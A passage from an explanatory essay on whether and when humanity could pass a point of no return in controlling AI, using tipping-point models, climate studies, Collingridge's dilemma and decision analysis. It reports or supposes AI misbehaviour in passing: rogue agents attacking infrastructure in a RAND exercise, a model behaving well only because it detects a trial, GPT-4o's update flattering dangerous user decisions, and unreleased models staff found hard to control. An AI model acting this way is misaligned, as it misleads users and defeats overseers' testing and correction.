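In the example, the pressure jumped, but a slow rise has a similar result. Li, Ye and colleagues (2019), in *Time-Dependent Saddle Node Bifurcation*, let the pressure rise at a steady speed V. They call the moment when it crosses the threshold the "breaking time" and show that the point of no return always comes later. In the equation above, the gap between the two is about

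2.338 ÷ V^(1/3)

If r rises by 0.001 per unit of time, the gap is 23.4 units. The gap halves to 11.7 units if r rises eight times as fast. A slower rise therefore gives people more time to reverse it, even after r has crossed the threshold.

But Li and colleagues place the point of no return at the runaway, which is 26.8 in the first example, rather than at 22.1. They assume a rescuer who can reverse the pressure as quickly and strongly as necessary. A rescuer with less speed or strength would have to act earlier. This is the objection about the falling ball and the net in mathematical form.

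Climate researchers similarly ask how far a system can go past a threshold, and for how long, and still recover. They call these temporary crossings overshoots. In *Inverse-square law between time and amplitude for crossing tipping thresholds*, Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber (2017) found that for small, slow overshoots the limit depends on the size of the overshoot multiplied by the square of its duration, so an overshoot four times as large is safe for only half as long.

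They tested this on a simplified model of the Indian summer monsoon, in which the monsoon shuts down if the land reflects too much sunlight. The model's threshold is a reflected share of about 0.53, compared with 0.47 today. The monsoon recovered when the share exceeded the threshold by up to 0.02 for 11 units of model time, but shut down when the share exceeded it by up to 0.03 for 13.3 units.

Enache, Kozak and colleagues (2024), in *Constraining safe and unsafe overshoots in saddle-node bifurcations*, found that large overshoots are more dangerous than this rule suggests. Their formula for an overshoot that begins and ends abruptly gives these limits for the first example, where r starts at −0.04 and returns there:

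| r during the overshoot | Longest safe duration |
|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 53.0 |
| 0.01 | 22.1 |
| 0.04 | 7.9 |
| 0.16 | 2.3 |
| 0.64 | 0.6 |

Each row has four times the overshoot of the row above. The safe time falls by a little more than half between rows near the top, but by almost three-quarters between the last two. Someone who learned from small overshoots how long a crisis could safely last would therefore wait too long in a large one.

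Within the equation, the line between recovery and runaway is sharp. Beekmann and Lux-Gottschalk (2026), in *Optimal Control of Nonautonomous Saddle Node Bifurcations*, consider the same temporary push at different speeds. The system recovers if the push passes quickly enough and runs away if it passes slowly enough. They prove that exactly one speed separates the two outcomes.

### When turning back causes the collapse

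Some systems collapse without crossing a threshold. *Tipping Phenomena and Points of No Return in Ecosystems* (O'Keeffe and Wieczorek, 2019) describes a model of plants and the animals that eat them. The animals thrive if plants grow a little faster each year, but if plant growth speeds up too quickly, the plants become too tall or overgrown to graze and the animals die out. This happens even though a stable population is possible at every moment, because conditions change faster than the animals can adjust.

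O'Keeffe and Wieczorek then looked at reversing the change, which sometimes saves the system and sometimes comes too late. In cases they call "points of return tipping", the system would have survived the change but collapses because of the reversal. A society that corrects course late on AI could face the same problem, because it would have to act fast and the speed could itself do damage. For example, hospitals that had adapted to AI over ten years might cope with losing it over another ten, but not overnight.

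The equation is also misleading because real systems eventually settle into another state instead of running away to infinity. People may be able to bring them back, but with more effort than prevention would have taken. *Investigating climate tipping points under various emission reduction and carbon capture scenarios* (Mendez and Farazmand, 2020) describes a simple climate model in which the temperature jumps by about 6 °C if carbon dioxide stays above about 478 parts per million for long enough. The hot state then remains stable until the concentration falls below 378, so reversing the jump requires cutting carbon dioxide by about 100 parts per million more than preventing it would have.

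People may also be able to choose among several new states after losing the old one. Nishikawa and Ott (2014), in *Controlling systems that drift through a tipping point*, simulated a system that could end in either a good or a bad state after tipping. A single push, only a few times larger than the random disturbances, could give it a 90% chance of reaching the good one. At some levels of disturbance, the push worked best a while after the system had passed the threshold. Earlier pushes were ineffective because later disturbances could undo them.

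For AI, this would mean that people who could no longer go back to living without it might still influence what kind of AI they lived with. Under the definition by plans, redirecting AI counts as changing its course, so they would not yet have reached the point of no return. But the method works only on unusual systems, in which tiny differences decide where the system ends up, and it needs an accurate model of the system. Nishikawa and Ott say that even climate models are not yet good enough.

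### Why the chance of recovery can still fall gradually

Even if the loss itself is sudden, people who don't know exactly when it will come should expect their chance of recovery to fall gradually. Go back to the first example, but suppose that nobody can measure x and that the pressure after the jump is equally likely to be 0.005, 0.01 or 0.02. Resetting r to −0.04 then works until t = 34.8, 22.1 or 13.5 respectively. The chance that a reset works is therefore

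- 100% until t = 13.5;
- 67% from then until t = 22.1;
- 33% from then until t = 34.8;
- zero after that.

With hundreds of possible values instead of three, the steps would merge into a smooth slope. The deadline for acting is t = 22.1 for at least an even chance of success and t = 13.5 for certainty. Random disturbances have a similar effect. Ritchie and colleagues found that such disturbances can tip a system even if the pressure never crosses the threshold, so nobody can say for certain which attempts will succeed.

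Climate researchers have calculated a point of no return for a real problem in this way. Aengenheyster, Feng and colleagues (2018), in *The point of no return for climate action*, asked how late governments could start cutting emissions and still keep warming below 2 °C in 2100. They built a simple climate model with random variation, based on the results of many larger ones, and ran it thousands of times. The latest starting year depends on how quickly governments then switch to renewable energy and how sure they want to be of success:

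| Chance of success required | Renewable share rises 2 points a year | Renewable share rises 5 points a year | Emissions stop at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2040 | 2050 | 2056 |
| 67% | 2035 | 2045 | 2051 |
| 90% | 2026 | 2036 | 2042 |
| 95% | 2022 | 2032 | 2038 |

The dates range from 2022 to 2056, although the climate and the target are the same throughout. Removing large amounts of carbon dioxide from the air late in the century would add 6 to 8 years. Changing the climate model's settings moved the dates by only a few years. Most of the 34-year range comes from what people are willing to do and how much risk they accept.

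The chance of meeting the climate target falls smoothly as action is delayed, with no sudden drop at 2035. Aengenheyster and colleagues arrived at that year by requiring a two-thirds chance of success and assuming a moderate switch to renewables. They could calculate how the chance falls with delay because physics links emissions to temperature closely enough to simulate. Nobody has a similar model of how a law, an accident or a new data centre would change human influence over AI. Estimating a point of no return for AI would require similar choices about acceptable risk and the speed of the response, and the result would be much less certain.

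### Single acts and slow erosion

Publishing a model's weights is one of the clearest examples of a single act that removes options, since nobody can recall the weights afterwards. But how much this matters depends on what people could already download. If ten similar models are public, releasing an eleventh takes away hardly any options.

A series of sharp losses can therefore look gradual. Suppose a government starts out certain that it could contain the misuse of AI, and each new release leaves it with 97% of its previous chance of doing so. No release lowers that chance by more than 3 percentage points. The chance is still 51% after 22 releases and falls just below 50% after the 23rd, though that release was no worse than the others. If the government had wanted at least a 60% chance, it would have fallen short at the 17th release instead.

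A president could also hand over a military command with one signature, but the handover would be irreversible at once only if it gave away the power to undo it. Suppose a country lets an AI system control its air defences because people react too slowly to incoming missiles. The next president could cancel the order as long as the old control rooms still worked and trained officers could staff them. If the country closed the control rooms and the officers retired, it would lose that option over several years. But if the order also let the system decide who could change its instructions, the country might lose control of its air defences on the day the president signed it.

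The vote on Agent-4 in *AI 2027* combines a sharp moment with a gradual loss. The committee decides in one meeting, but months of earlier decisions have left it little choice.

The loss of skills looks more gradual, as people delegate a little more each year and practise a little less, but it may not stay that way. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) models two abilities that support each other: reasoning about unfamiliar problems, and knowledge built up through experience. AI can strengthen or weaken each ability and the links between them. Both abilities decline smoothly under some settings, but under others, weakening the link from reasoning to knowledge eventually removes the stable state altogether, as in the first example. Park and colleagues' model has a similar threshold. Once AI is more capable than a fully skilled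 person, complete dependence is the only stable state left.

Nobody has measured these settings in people. Jolakoski and colleagues call irreversible decline caused by AI a hypothesis, and point out that existing studies cover only short periods and particular tasks. Their model is useful mainly because it shows that the same slow habit could lead to a sharp or a gradual loss, so we can infer little from the slowness of the habit about which would happen.

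Erosion in one part of society could also tip another. *A Criterion for Safe Overshoot in Coupled Tipping Systems* (2026) examines overshoots in systems where one part can push the next past its threshold. An economy might recover from a few years of extreme dependence on AI, but a government that lost most of its tax revenue during those years might not. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument about the economy, culture and the state, though without equations. Jedlička accuses them of leaving out resistance, which, if strong enough, could instead stop a decline before it became self-sustaining.

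### Is there a natural break at all?

The reader who used the falling ball against Kokotajlo thought influence over the future shrinks gradually, and would want an explanation for any single turning point. Another reader suggested that if AI can't be made safe, the point of no return was 1837, the year Charles Babbage described a programmable computer.

Tipping models offer one such explanation. In these models, a break occurs when a change strengthens itself, as when unskilled people delegate more and so become less skilled, or when AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Anyone who predicts a sharp point should therefore identify the feedback and show that it is strong enough to overcome opposing forces. Calling the change a "tipping point" does not show this. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues, 2026) notes that definitions of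 the term often include abruptness and irreversibility, so applying it to AI may assume what is in dispute.

The continuum view is probably right about humanity's influence as a whole, which depends on thousands of companies, laws and habits. It is less convincing about particular plans, which can fail suddenly. For example, a plan to keep a model private fails on the day someone publishes the weights.

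Others replied that people who plan still need an approximate date, even if it simplifies what happens. The people choosing careers whom Kokotajlo had in mind can manage without a sharp boundary, though, if they have some idea of how fast their influence is shrinking. For example, suppose it halves every three years and never reaches zero. A project that takes seven years and would be worth three times as much as a one-year project at today's influence is then worth

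3 × 0.5^(7/3) = 0.60

when it finishes, compared with 0.5^(1/3) = 0.79 for the shorter one. The shorter project is the better choice, although no point of no return exists in this example.

A date is more useful to a group than to an individual, because the group's members have to act together. The law sets an age of adulthood because courts and employers need a common rule, even though people mature gradually. Henk Dijkstra, one of Aengenheyster's co-authors, hoped that "having a deadline" would make politicians feel more urgency, according to Utrecht University's *Deadline for climate action*.

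A deadline can also do harm if people forget the choices behind it. For the climate, 2035 is the last year to start the moderate plan with a two-thirds chance of success. A government that missed it would still have until 2045 to start the faster plan with the same chance. But someone who hears only that the point of no return is 2035 might give up in 2036.

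## Could anyone recognise the point before it had passed?

Nobody can observe a point of no return directly, because whether it has passed depends on what would have happened if people had tried each of the plans open to them. They can see the results only of the plans they do try.

If a government orders a halt to AI development in 2030 and the halt works, that is good evidence that the point had not passed by then. If the halt fails, the point may have passed, but the government may also have picked a poor plan or been unlucky with a good one. A plan with a 60% chance of success still fails four times in ten. To show that it was too late, someone would have to show that every plan open to the government had a poor chance, including plans nobody thought of.

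Hindsight is of limited help. OpenAI could work out afterwards that wider monitoring would have caught the Hugging Face attack sooner, because the question concerned one tool and a set of agents that had left records. A historian asking whether a treaty signed in 2026 would have held has no such records, because no government signed it.

Good outcomes can be just as hard to interpret. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Edward Parson, a professor of environmental law, describes how some experts feared in the early 1970s that genetically modified organisms might spread out of control, and later that new particle accelerators might set off a process that destroyed the Earth. Other experts thought these risks remote or impossible. Scientists assessed the dangers and went ahead, and nothing terrible happened. Parson says this may have been careful risk management, or people may have taken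 a dangerous step and been lucky.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described a related problem in his book *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change it but don't know what harm it will do. They learn about the harm once the technology is widely used, but by then companies, workers and customers depend on it and resist change. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights, Is It Innovation* (2025) applies to AI Collingridge's statement that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen".

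The best chance of correcting a mistake may therefore come somewhere in the middle. These invented figures show why:

| Year | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that people recognise the harm | 10% | 30% | 60% | 80% | 95% |
| Chance that they can correct it if they do | 90% | 80% | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Chance of both | 9% | 24% | 36% | 24% | 10% |

Parson points out that, historically, the dilemma has not always prevented people from controlling a technology. Collingridge thought nuclear power was the strongest example of the dilemma, yet it has proved much safer than people feared in the 1970s. Parson cites estimates that the Chernobyl accident killed about 35 people soon afterwards and will eventually kill about 4,000 more through cancer. Pollution from American coal-fired power stations killed an estimated 13,200 people in 2010 alone. Engineers could not predict every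 way a reactor might fail, but there were few reactors, competent organisations ran most of them, and almost everyone agreed that they needed strict safety rules.

Regulators have also done well when a new technology causes harm in a familiar way. They knew that smoke is bad for people without having to foresee how cars would develop. They often acted late, after millions of polluting cars were on the road, but they caught up. Parson adds that catching up works only if nature does not collapse suddenly or irreversibly in the meantime.

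AI looks more like the technologies that Parson finds hard to control. Much of the harm, such as lost skills or lost political influence, depends on how people respond to AI, so nobody can work it out by studying the machines alone. Parson also names AI as an example of a loosely defined technology, and a law about such a technology can easily cover the wrong things. Legal institutions also tend to fall behind technological change, which *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) calls the "pacing problem".

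*Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (Liebert and Schmidt, 2010) also criticises the dilemma for treating society as an outsider that waits for a technology's effects and then tries to steer it. But researchers and funders shape a technology from within, and other people can judge its purpose before they know its effects. Before anyone has built a superintelligence, for example, people can argue about whether anyone should.

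Collingridge did not think the dilemma was hopeless either. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling (2018) complain that many writers cite the dilemma but ignore most of his proposals for dealing with it. He wanted societies to choose technologies they could correct easily, keep several alternatives in use, and keep checking technologies once they were established. In the table, if people kept the chance of correcting the harm at 60% instead of letting it fall, the chance of success in year 8 would be 57% instead of 10%.

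He also listed features that make a technology hard to change: long lead times, large units, heavy investment and a need for specialised infrastructure. People can look for these without knowing what harm the technology will do. A data centre that takes years to plan, costs billions and needs its own power supply has all four, while a small model that a hospital runs on its own computers, with the old procedure still in use, has hardly any.

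Genus and Stirling note that Collingridge did not explain how to decide which people a technology affects, or how to give them real influence over powerful companies. He did recognise that competition leads rivals to perfect the same technology and neglect the alternatives, which makes it harder to keep several technologies in use.

### Do systems give a warning before they tip?

Even if nobody can foresee the harm, the system might show warning signs. Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009) suggested in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* that systems as different as lakes, financial markets and the climate might show similar signs as they approach a tipping threshold.

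The best-known sign is slower recovery from small shocks. In the tipping equation dx/dt = x² + r, the system rests at −√(−r). If a shock moves it a small distance u away, then

du/dt ≈ −2√(−r) × u

The shock therefore fades to about 37% of its size in 1 ÷ (2√(−r)) units of time. As r rises towards the threshold at zero, that time grows without limit. Shocks also start to pile up before earlier ones have faded, so each reading of x becomes more like the one before and the fluctuations get larger:

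| r | Time for a shock to fade to 37% | Correlation between readings one unit apart | Variance, compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.04 | 2.5 | 0.67 | 1 |
| −0.01 | 5 | 0.82 | 2 |
| −0.0025 | 10 | 0.90 | 4 |
| −0.0001 | 50 | 0.98 | 20 |

Someone could notice these changes without knowing the equation, but they appear only if the pressure rises slowly. When r jumps from −0.04 to 0.01, the system moves from the top row of the table to beyond the threshold with no warning in the readings. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026) explains that a system can also tip without warning because of a large random disturbance, or because conditions change too fast for it to keep up. Even when the warning signs appear, they don't show when the system will tip.

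Warning signs can also be false alarms. Fluctuations can grow because the weather has become more variable, and *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* (Jäger and Füllsack, 2019) identifies classes of systems that always show the signs and never tip. In a simulation described in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012), methods set to catch 90% of real cases also raised an alarm in about half of the cases where nothing was wrong. If one system in ten were really approaching a threshold, such a method applied to 100 systems would raise 9 correct alarms and about 45 false ones, so only about one alarm in six would be real.

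Watching several signs at once catches more real cases but also adds false alarms, as *Global assessment of early warning signs that temperature could undergo regime shifts* points out. If four independent signs each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^4, or about 19%.

The signs have performed poorly outside simulations. In *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (2023), O'Brien, Deb and colleagues tested them on plankton records from nine lakes, some going back to the 1960s and 1970s. Most of the signs did no better than chance, and a machine-learning method also performed poorly. Lakes are the textbook example of tipping, yet only 4 of the 18 plankton populations showed the kind of transition the theory describes.

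Results for honeybees were similar. Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, found that the signs became statistically significant in a simulated colony with up to 10,000 days of data, or more than 27 years. Beekeepers rarely have records that long. The signs also appeared in real hives, but they barely distinguished the colonies that later collapsed from those that survived. A fall in the hive's average temperature was a slightly better guide, though still a weak one.

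Some earlier successes may have come from the way researchers chose their cases. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012) shows that if researchers study only systems known to have collapsed, some will have collapsed by chance, and the last readings before the collapse can look just like a warning.

AI is a much harder case than lakes or bees. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes report that each estimate needs at least 30 to 50 readings and that researchers often use half of a record for each estimate, which means a record of 60 to 100 readings. A yearly survey of how well doctors worked without AI would take at least 60 years to become useful. A monthly survey would take five to eight years, during which the AI would have changed many times. Changing the test partway through can also create a false trend, and AI researchers regularly replace their tests because the old ones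 become too easy for new models.

Watching many similar transitions would make the point easier to recognise, but AI offers few to watch. *Just Before Collapse* (Kloor, 2009) quotes Scheffer and colleagues, who thought people might find the thresholds in systems where they can observe many transitions, such as lakes. Nobody has observed many countries becoming dependent on AI and recorded which of them could still give it up.

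People could measure recovery more directly by causing a small shock themselves, as Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes recommend for ecosystems. A hospital could switch off its AI for a day every few months and time how long the staff took to get back to normal speed. If they took longer each time, the hospital would know that giving up AI was becoming harder. Staff would learn little from the test about other hospitals, and nothing about whether an AI system was hiding its behaviour.

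### A crisis with an unknown attacker

Officials may also fail to recognise what is happening during an emergency. Smith and colleagues at RAND tested how people would respond to one in a crisis exercise called *Infinite Potential*. In each two-hour run, 10 to 16 players took the roles of senior members of the US National Security Council and had to agree on advice for the president.

In the first turn, a cyberattack had hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries were reporting similar attacks. The players did not know who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack. The agents had spread around the world and were taking over factories, and nobody knew their goals.

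RAND ran the exercise four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials, and 11 of those were in the same group. The other 33 players were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

The players' advice in the first turn depended on whom they suspected. If China was responsible, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to prevent China's next move, perhaps around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks before the agents spread further. The United States could hardly prepare to fight China and ask for its help in the same week, so by the time a wrong guess was corrected, it could be too late for the right response to work.

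Players also said that not knowing whether more attacks were coming would make them act more aggressively. An unidentified rogue AI could therefore make a war between countries more likely without intending to.

They looked for "no-regret" measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots. Hugging Face later did something similar against its own unidentified intruders.

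Four runs of a single scenario can't show how often real officials would guess wrong. The exercise also made recognition easier than it would be in a real crisis, because the organisers told the players the answer after one imaginary week. Real evidence might stay ambiguous for months, and the AI might plant false clues.

### Deciding without knowing where the point is

People who can't locate the point of no return still have to choose between going ahead and waiting. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that people who make an irreversible choice lose something easy to overlook, the chance to use what they learn later. The value of keeping that chance is called option value.

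Suppose that going ahead with a new AI system brings a gain of 10 in each of two periods, but there is a 20% chance that the system is dangerous and causes an irreversible loss of 100. Going ahead now is worth, on average,

10 + 10 − 0.2 × 100 = 0

Now suppose that waiting for one period would reveal whether the system is dangerous. People would give up the first gain, then go ahead only if the system was safe. Waiting is worth

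0.8 × 10 = 8

Waiting is better here, but a larger gain would make going ahead better. If the gain were 20 per period, going ahead would be worth 20 + 20 − 20 = 20, and waiting only 0.8 × 20 = 16. With these risks, the two choices are equally good when the gain is about 16.7 per period. People who agree about the danger of AI may therefore disagree about whether to pause it because they expect different benefits.

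The calculation also depends on what people learn while they wait. If they learn nothing, they face the same 20% risk in the second period with only one period of gains left. With a gain of 10, going ahead then would be worth 10 − 20 = −10, so they would never go ahead, and waiting would be worth zero. With a gain of 20, waiting would also be worth zero, compared with 20 for going ahead at once. With a gain of 15, going ahead at once is worth 10, and waiting is worth 12 multiplied by the chance that research settles the question in time. Waiting is then better only if that chance is above 83%, so a pause without a research programme could easily be worse than no pause.

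A single company or country may not be able to wait in this sense. If a rival goes ahead with a dangerous system and everyone suffers the loss, waiting is worth 8 − 20 = −12. To get the full value of waiting, the company or country needs an agreement that makes its rivals wait too.

Sometimes people can find out where a threshold is only by risking crossing it. *A Class of Singular Control Problems with Tipping Points* (Décamps, Gensbittel and colleagues, 2026) models people who draw on a resource, such as a forest or a fishery, that will collapse if it falls below some unknown level. While the resource stays above its lowest level so far, they run no risk of crossing the threshold and learn nothing new about it. Each new low tells them more about where the threshold is but could also cause the collapse.

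A limited trial is a way to go a little further. Suppose that waiting teaches nothing, but a small trial of the AI system brings a gain of 2 in the first period and shows whether the system is dangerous. If it is, there is a one-in-four chance that the trial itself causes the full loss. The trial is then worth

2 − 0.2 × 0.25 × 100 + 0.8 × 10 = 5

This is better than going ahead fully or doing nothing, both of which are worth zero. If a dangerous system had an even chance of causing the loss during the trial, the trial would also be worth zero.

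The trial is much less useful if it can miss the danger. Décamps and colleagues mention other models in which people cross the threshold without noticing and the catastrophe comes later. If the trial reveals only half of the dangerous systems, then one in nine of those that seem safe is still dangerous. Going ahead after a clean result would then be worth about 10 − 11 = −1, so it would not be justified. An AI system that behaved well because it detected that it was in a trial would make the trial miss the danger.

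In Décamps and colleagues' model, the best policy is sometimes to find the threshold as quickly as possible. But people in the model can still turn to a worse alternative after the collapse. The policy may suit a fishery, where people can find other work, but it is poor advice if the threshold is the permanent loss of control over AI.

### False alarms and giving up too soon

The harm from a false alarm is whatever people give up in response. Suppose again that only one alarm in six is real, that a real one means a loss of 100, and that a halt would prevent the loss. Halting after an alarm then prevents an average loss of about 17. If the halt itself causes a loss of 10, it is worth ordering after every alarm, even though it will prove unnecessary five times out of six. If it causes a loss of 30, officials would do better to ignore the alarm. Less disruptive responses, such as pausing one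 system for a day, let people act on weaker evidence.

False alarms also make people less willing to listen. If only one alarm in six is real, there is a 58% chance that the first three are all false, so a public that stopped listening after three would probably miss the first real one. Stix and colleagues warn that without an agreed definition of loss of control, officials could "cry wolf" over minor incidents and make the whole danger seem far-fetched. They could also overlook early signs of a serious incident. It may help if people who raise an alarm give a probability and say beforehand what would prove them wrong.

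Fatalism is the opposite mistake, in which people decide that the point has passed and stop trying. Liebert and Schmidt note that Collingridge's dilemma can encourage this "control pessimism", the belief that society cannot deliberately shape a technology. Ending an effort is reasonable if it has no chance of working, but people need to be very sure of that. Suppose an effort means giving up 5 units of value and, if the point has not passed, has an even chance of preventing a loss of 100. The effort is worth making if there is more than a 10% chance that the point has not passed, so someone who is 85% sure that it is too late should still try.

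Fatalism can also be self-fulfilling. If researchers leave the field and governments dismiss their inspectors because they think it is too late, nobody will be able to carry out plans that would have worked. Later observers would see that nobody had stopped AI and might wrongly conclude that the pessimists had been right.

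## Has the point already been passed?

Several writers believe that a point of no return has already passed. They rarely explain who has lost which power over AI, or how much that person or country would have given up to use it, which makes their claims hard to judge.

### Is there too little time to make AI safe?

Gardels made the boldest claim in July 2026, shortly after the Hugging Face attack, in *AI Has Already Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*. The piece draws on a podcast interview with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Russell describes a "loss-of-control transition", when AI becomes so capable that it achieves its objectives whether or not people share them, and "we no longer have a say in what happens".

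Russell adds that an earlier transition is much harder to notice. It comes when AI is going to reach that level before researchers can work out how to control it. Most of the people Russell talks to think this has already happened, but they are not a representative sample of experts. Gardels goes further in the title and also writes that AI has now crossed the later threshold. Russell's quoted words put only the earlier transition in the past.

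Suppose AI is 6 years from the loss-of-control level and researchers need 9 years to solve the control problem. The earlier transition has then passed. But if companies cut the speed of AI progress to two-thirds while safety research continued as before, AI would take 9 years to reach that level and the researchers would finish in time. If companies first carried on at full speed for t years, they would then have to cut the speed to

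(6 − t) ÷ (9 − t)

of what it is today. That is a half after 3 years and a quarter after 5. People can therefore undo Russell's earlier transition, but the longer they wait, the more drastically they have to slow down. They would have to slow down even more if safety researchers needed newer models to learn from.

For a company that refuses to slow down, the point may well have passed. Russell thinks a company that paused alone would go out of business, but notes that Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, have both said they would stop if everyone else did. One chief executive told Russell that governments would not step in until a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. The executive was still assuming that governments could intervene afterwards.

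### Has the will to stop already gone?

One reader of Alfour's essay thought the soft point had clearly passed already. That is probably right if it means that few people would agree to switch off every AI system tomorrow, from spam filters to hospital scanners, without a disaster to prompt them. But the same people might give up one dangerous model, or give up much more after a serious accident.

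Another reader, commenting on *AI Timelines and Points of No Return*, proposed instead that the point passes once even the most powerful people can no longer detect misalignment in an AI system or respond to it. OpenAI could still do both in July 2026, though it was slow.

The reader added that if nobody had caught Agent-4, the misaligned system in *AI 2027*, the point would have come earlier, when its developers made decisions such as using too little compute to check its alignment. A real company could have made a decision like that this year without anyone realising how much it mattered. *The Closing Window*, a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, warns that it may be impossible to know when a point of no return arrives. Nobody can rule out that one has already passed unnoticed. This uncertainty is a reason to check AI systems more carefully, and it doesn't show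 that it is too late to do so.

Alfour makes the narrower claim that no single country could now take the lead in banning superintelligence. A country acting alone could never have stopped developers everywhere else, so it may have lost only the ability to start a movement that others would join. Even if Alfour is right, several countries could still act together.

More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development, according to The AI Daily Brief. Critics replied that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that the companies could stop themselves. The statement shows that many insiders think governments still have time to act, but it isn't binding on any government.

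### Did GPT-4 cross a threshold for human skill?

One claim comes with a date. To find out whether real models had reached the threshold in their model of lost skills, Park and colleagues divided each AI model's scores on four tests by those of human experts, with a maximum of 1:

| Test | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| Programming | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| Medical licensing exam | 0.69 | 1.00 |
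| Bar exam for lawyers | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| Average | 0.57 | 0.86 |

On this measure, GPT-4 narrowly passed the threshold of about 0.85 when it came out in March 2023. But other researchers dispute its bar exam result, and a lower estimate brings GPT-4's average down to 0.83. The threshold also ranges from about 0.82 to 0.92, depending on the model's settings. The date it was passed is therefore very uncertain, although the later models that Park and colleagues tested scored 0.94 to 0.96, above the whole range.

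People might still have their skills, and be able to protect them, after crossing the threshold. In the simulation, compulsory practice and AI breakdowns still helped. When an AI with a capability of 0.90 was unavailable a quarter of the time, average skill ended at 0.35 instead of 0.13.

Exams are also a poor measure of whether AI can do a job, since a model can pass a medical exam without being able to run a clinic. Park and colleagues accept that their scores may be too high. Even if they are right about the threshold, they describe people losing the ability to work without AI. That loss would make banning a model more disruptive, but a government could still do it.

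### Did people lose most of their influence long ago?

Kokotajlo measured the loss against the influence people have today, but the critic who used the falling ball thought most of the loss had already happened, some of it as long ago as the time of the ancient Greeks.

Under the definition by plans, people may have more influence over the course of AI now than they did in ancient Greece or in 1960. The ancient Greeks had no plan for AI that they could lose, and Wiener saw the danger but had no realistic way to prevent it. The critic may still be right that someone who knew what was coming could have changed the course of AI more easily in 1960.

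Kokotajlo's moving baseline can't settle the question. A fairer test would compare the plans open to a particular actor now with those it had at a fixed date, such as 2020, when Kokotajlo wrote the post. This comparison could show that the actor has lost options or gained them. Since 2020, more efficient training has made a compute cap harder to enforce, but the European Commission has gained the power to restrict a model's access to the market.

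The people making these claims don't put a figure on the cost of acting, so the costs in this table are the ones their arguments seem to assume:

| Claim | Who has lost a power | The power | Cost they would accept | Does the claim hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too little time to control AI | AI companies | Making advanced AI safe before it arrives | No slowdown | Plausibly, but a slowdown could reverse it |
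| The soft point has passed | Society | Giving up AI | A small loss | Probably for all AI at once, but not for every single model |
| No country can lead | Any one country | Starting a worldwide ban on superintelligence | Acting before others agree | Unproven, and countries could still act together |
| GPT-4 crossed the threshold | People who delegate work | Keeping their skills | No compulsory practice | Unproven, and practice could still help |
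| Most influence went long ago | Humanity | Preventing AI from being invented | Almost anything | Yes, but people can still change how AI develops |

### How OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o

GPT-4o shows how a company's ability to withdraw a model can seem to disappear and then return. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model, and the new version praised whatever users told it, including plainly dangerous decisions. OpenAI reversed the update within days, according to 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese account of the campaign to save GPT-4o. This was a small course correction, because the company noticed the problem and undid it.

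In August 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on the day it launched GPT-5. Users protested, and within days OpenAI restored the old model for paying customers. OpenAI (2026) later said that some of these users had wanted more time to move their work to a new model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth". Judged only by events up to then, the episode could look like a soft point of no return, since OpenAI could switch the model off but chose not to.

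OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, six months after restoring it, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Campaigners objected that this understated demand, because ChatGPT had been switching people to newer models automatically and free users could not select GPT-4o at all. About thirty people held a vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters, and a petition to keep the model had 23,930 signatures by October, but this time OpenAI did not reverse its decision. Business and education customers could use GPT-4o in their own customised chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

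Other companies' software could still use GPT-4o after that. OpenAI scheduled the earliest version to shut down on 23 October 2026 and two later ones on 14 January 2027. It plans to retire more than 30 models between December 2026 and April 2027, including the original GPT-5.

OpenAI overcame its customers' resistance by improving the newer models and waiting for most people to switch. A society could not give up AI altogether this way, because the method depends on offering people another AI model. OpenAI also gave low use, not danger, as its reason for finally withdrawing the older model, although several families had sued the company over it.

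OpenAI could withdraw GPT-4o because it had never published the weights. In July 2026 a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group asked it to publish them, or at least to promise not to delete them. If OpenAI had published them, it could no longer have withdrawn the model. Storing the weights privately preserves an older model that people could go back to if a newer one proved dangerous. Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for as long as the company exists.

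### Models that companies keep to themselves

By November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both had models much more powerful than the ones they sold. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources, who said that many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely. In internal tests, researchers had found them difficult or impossible to control. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones.

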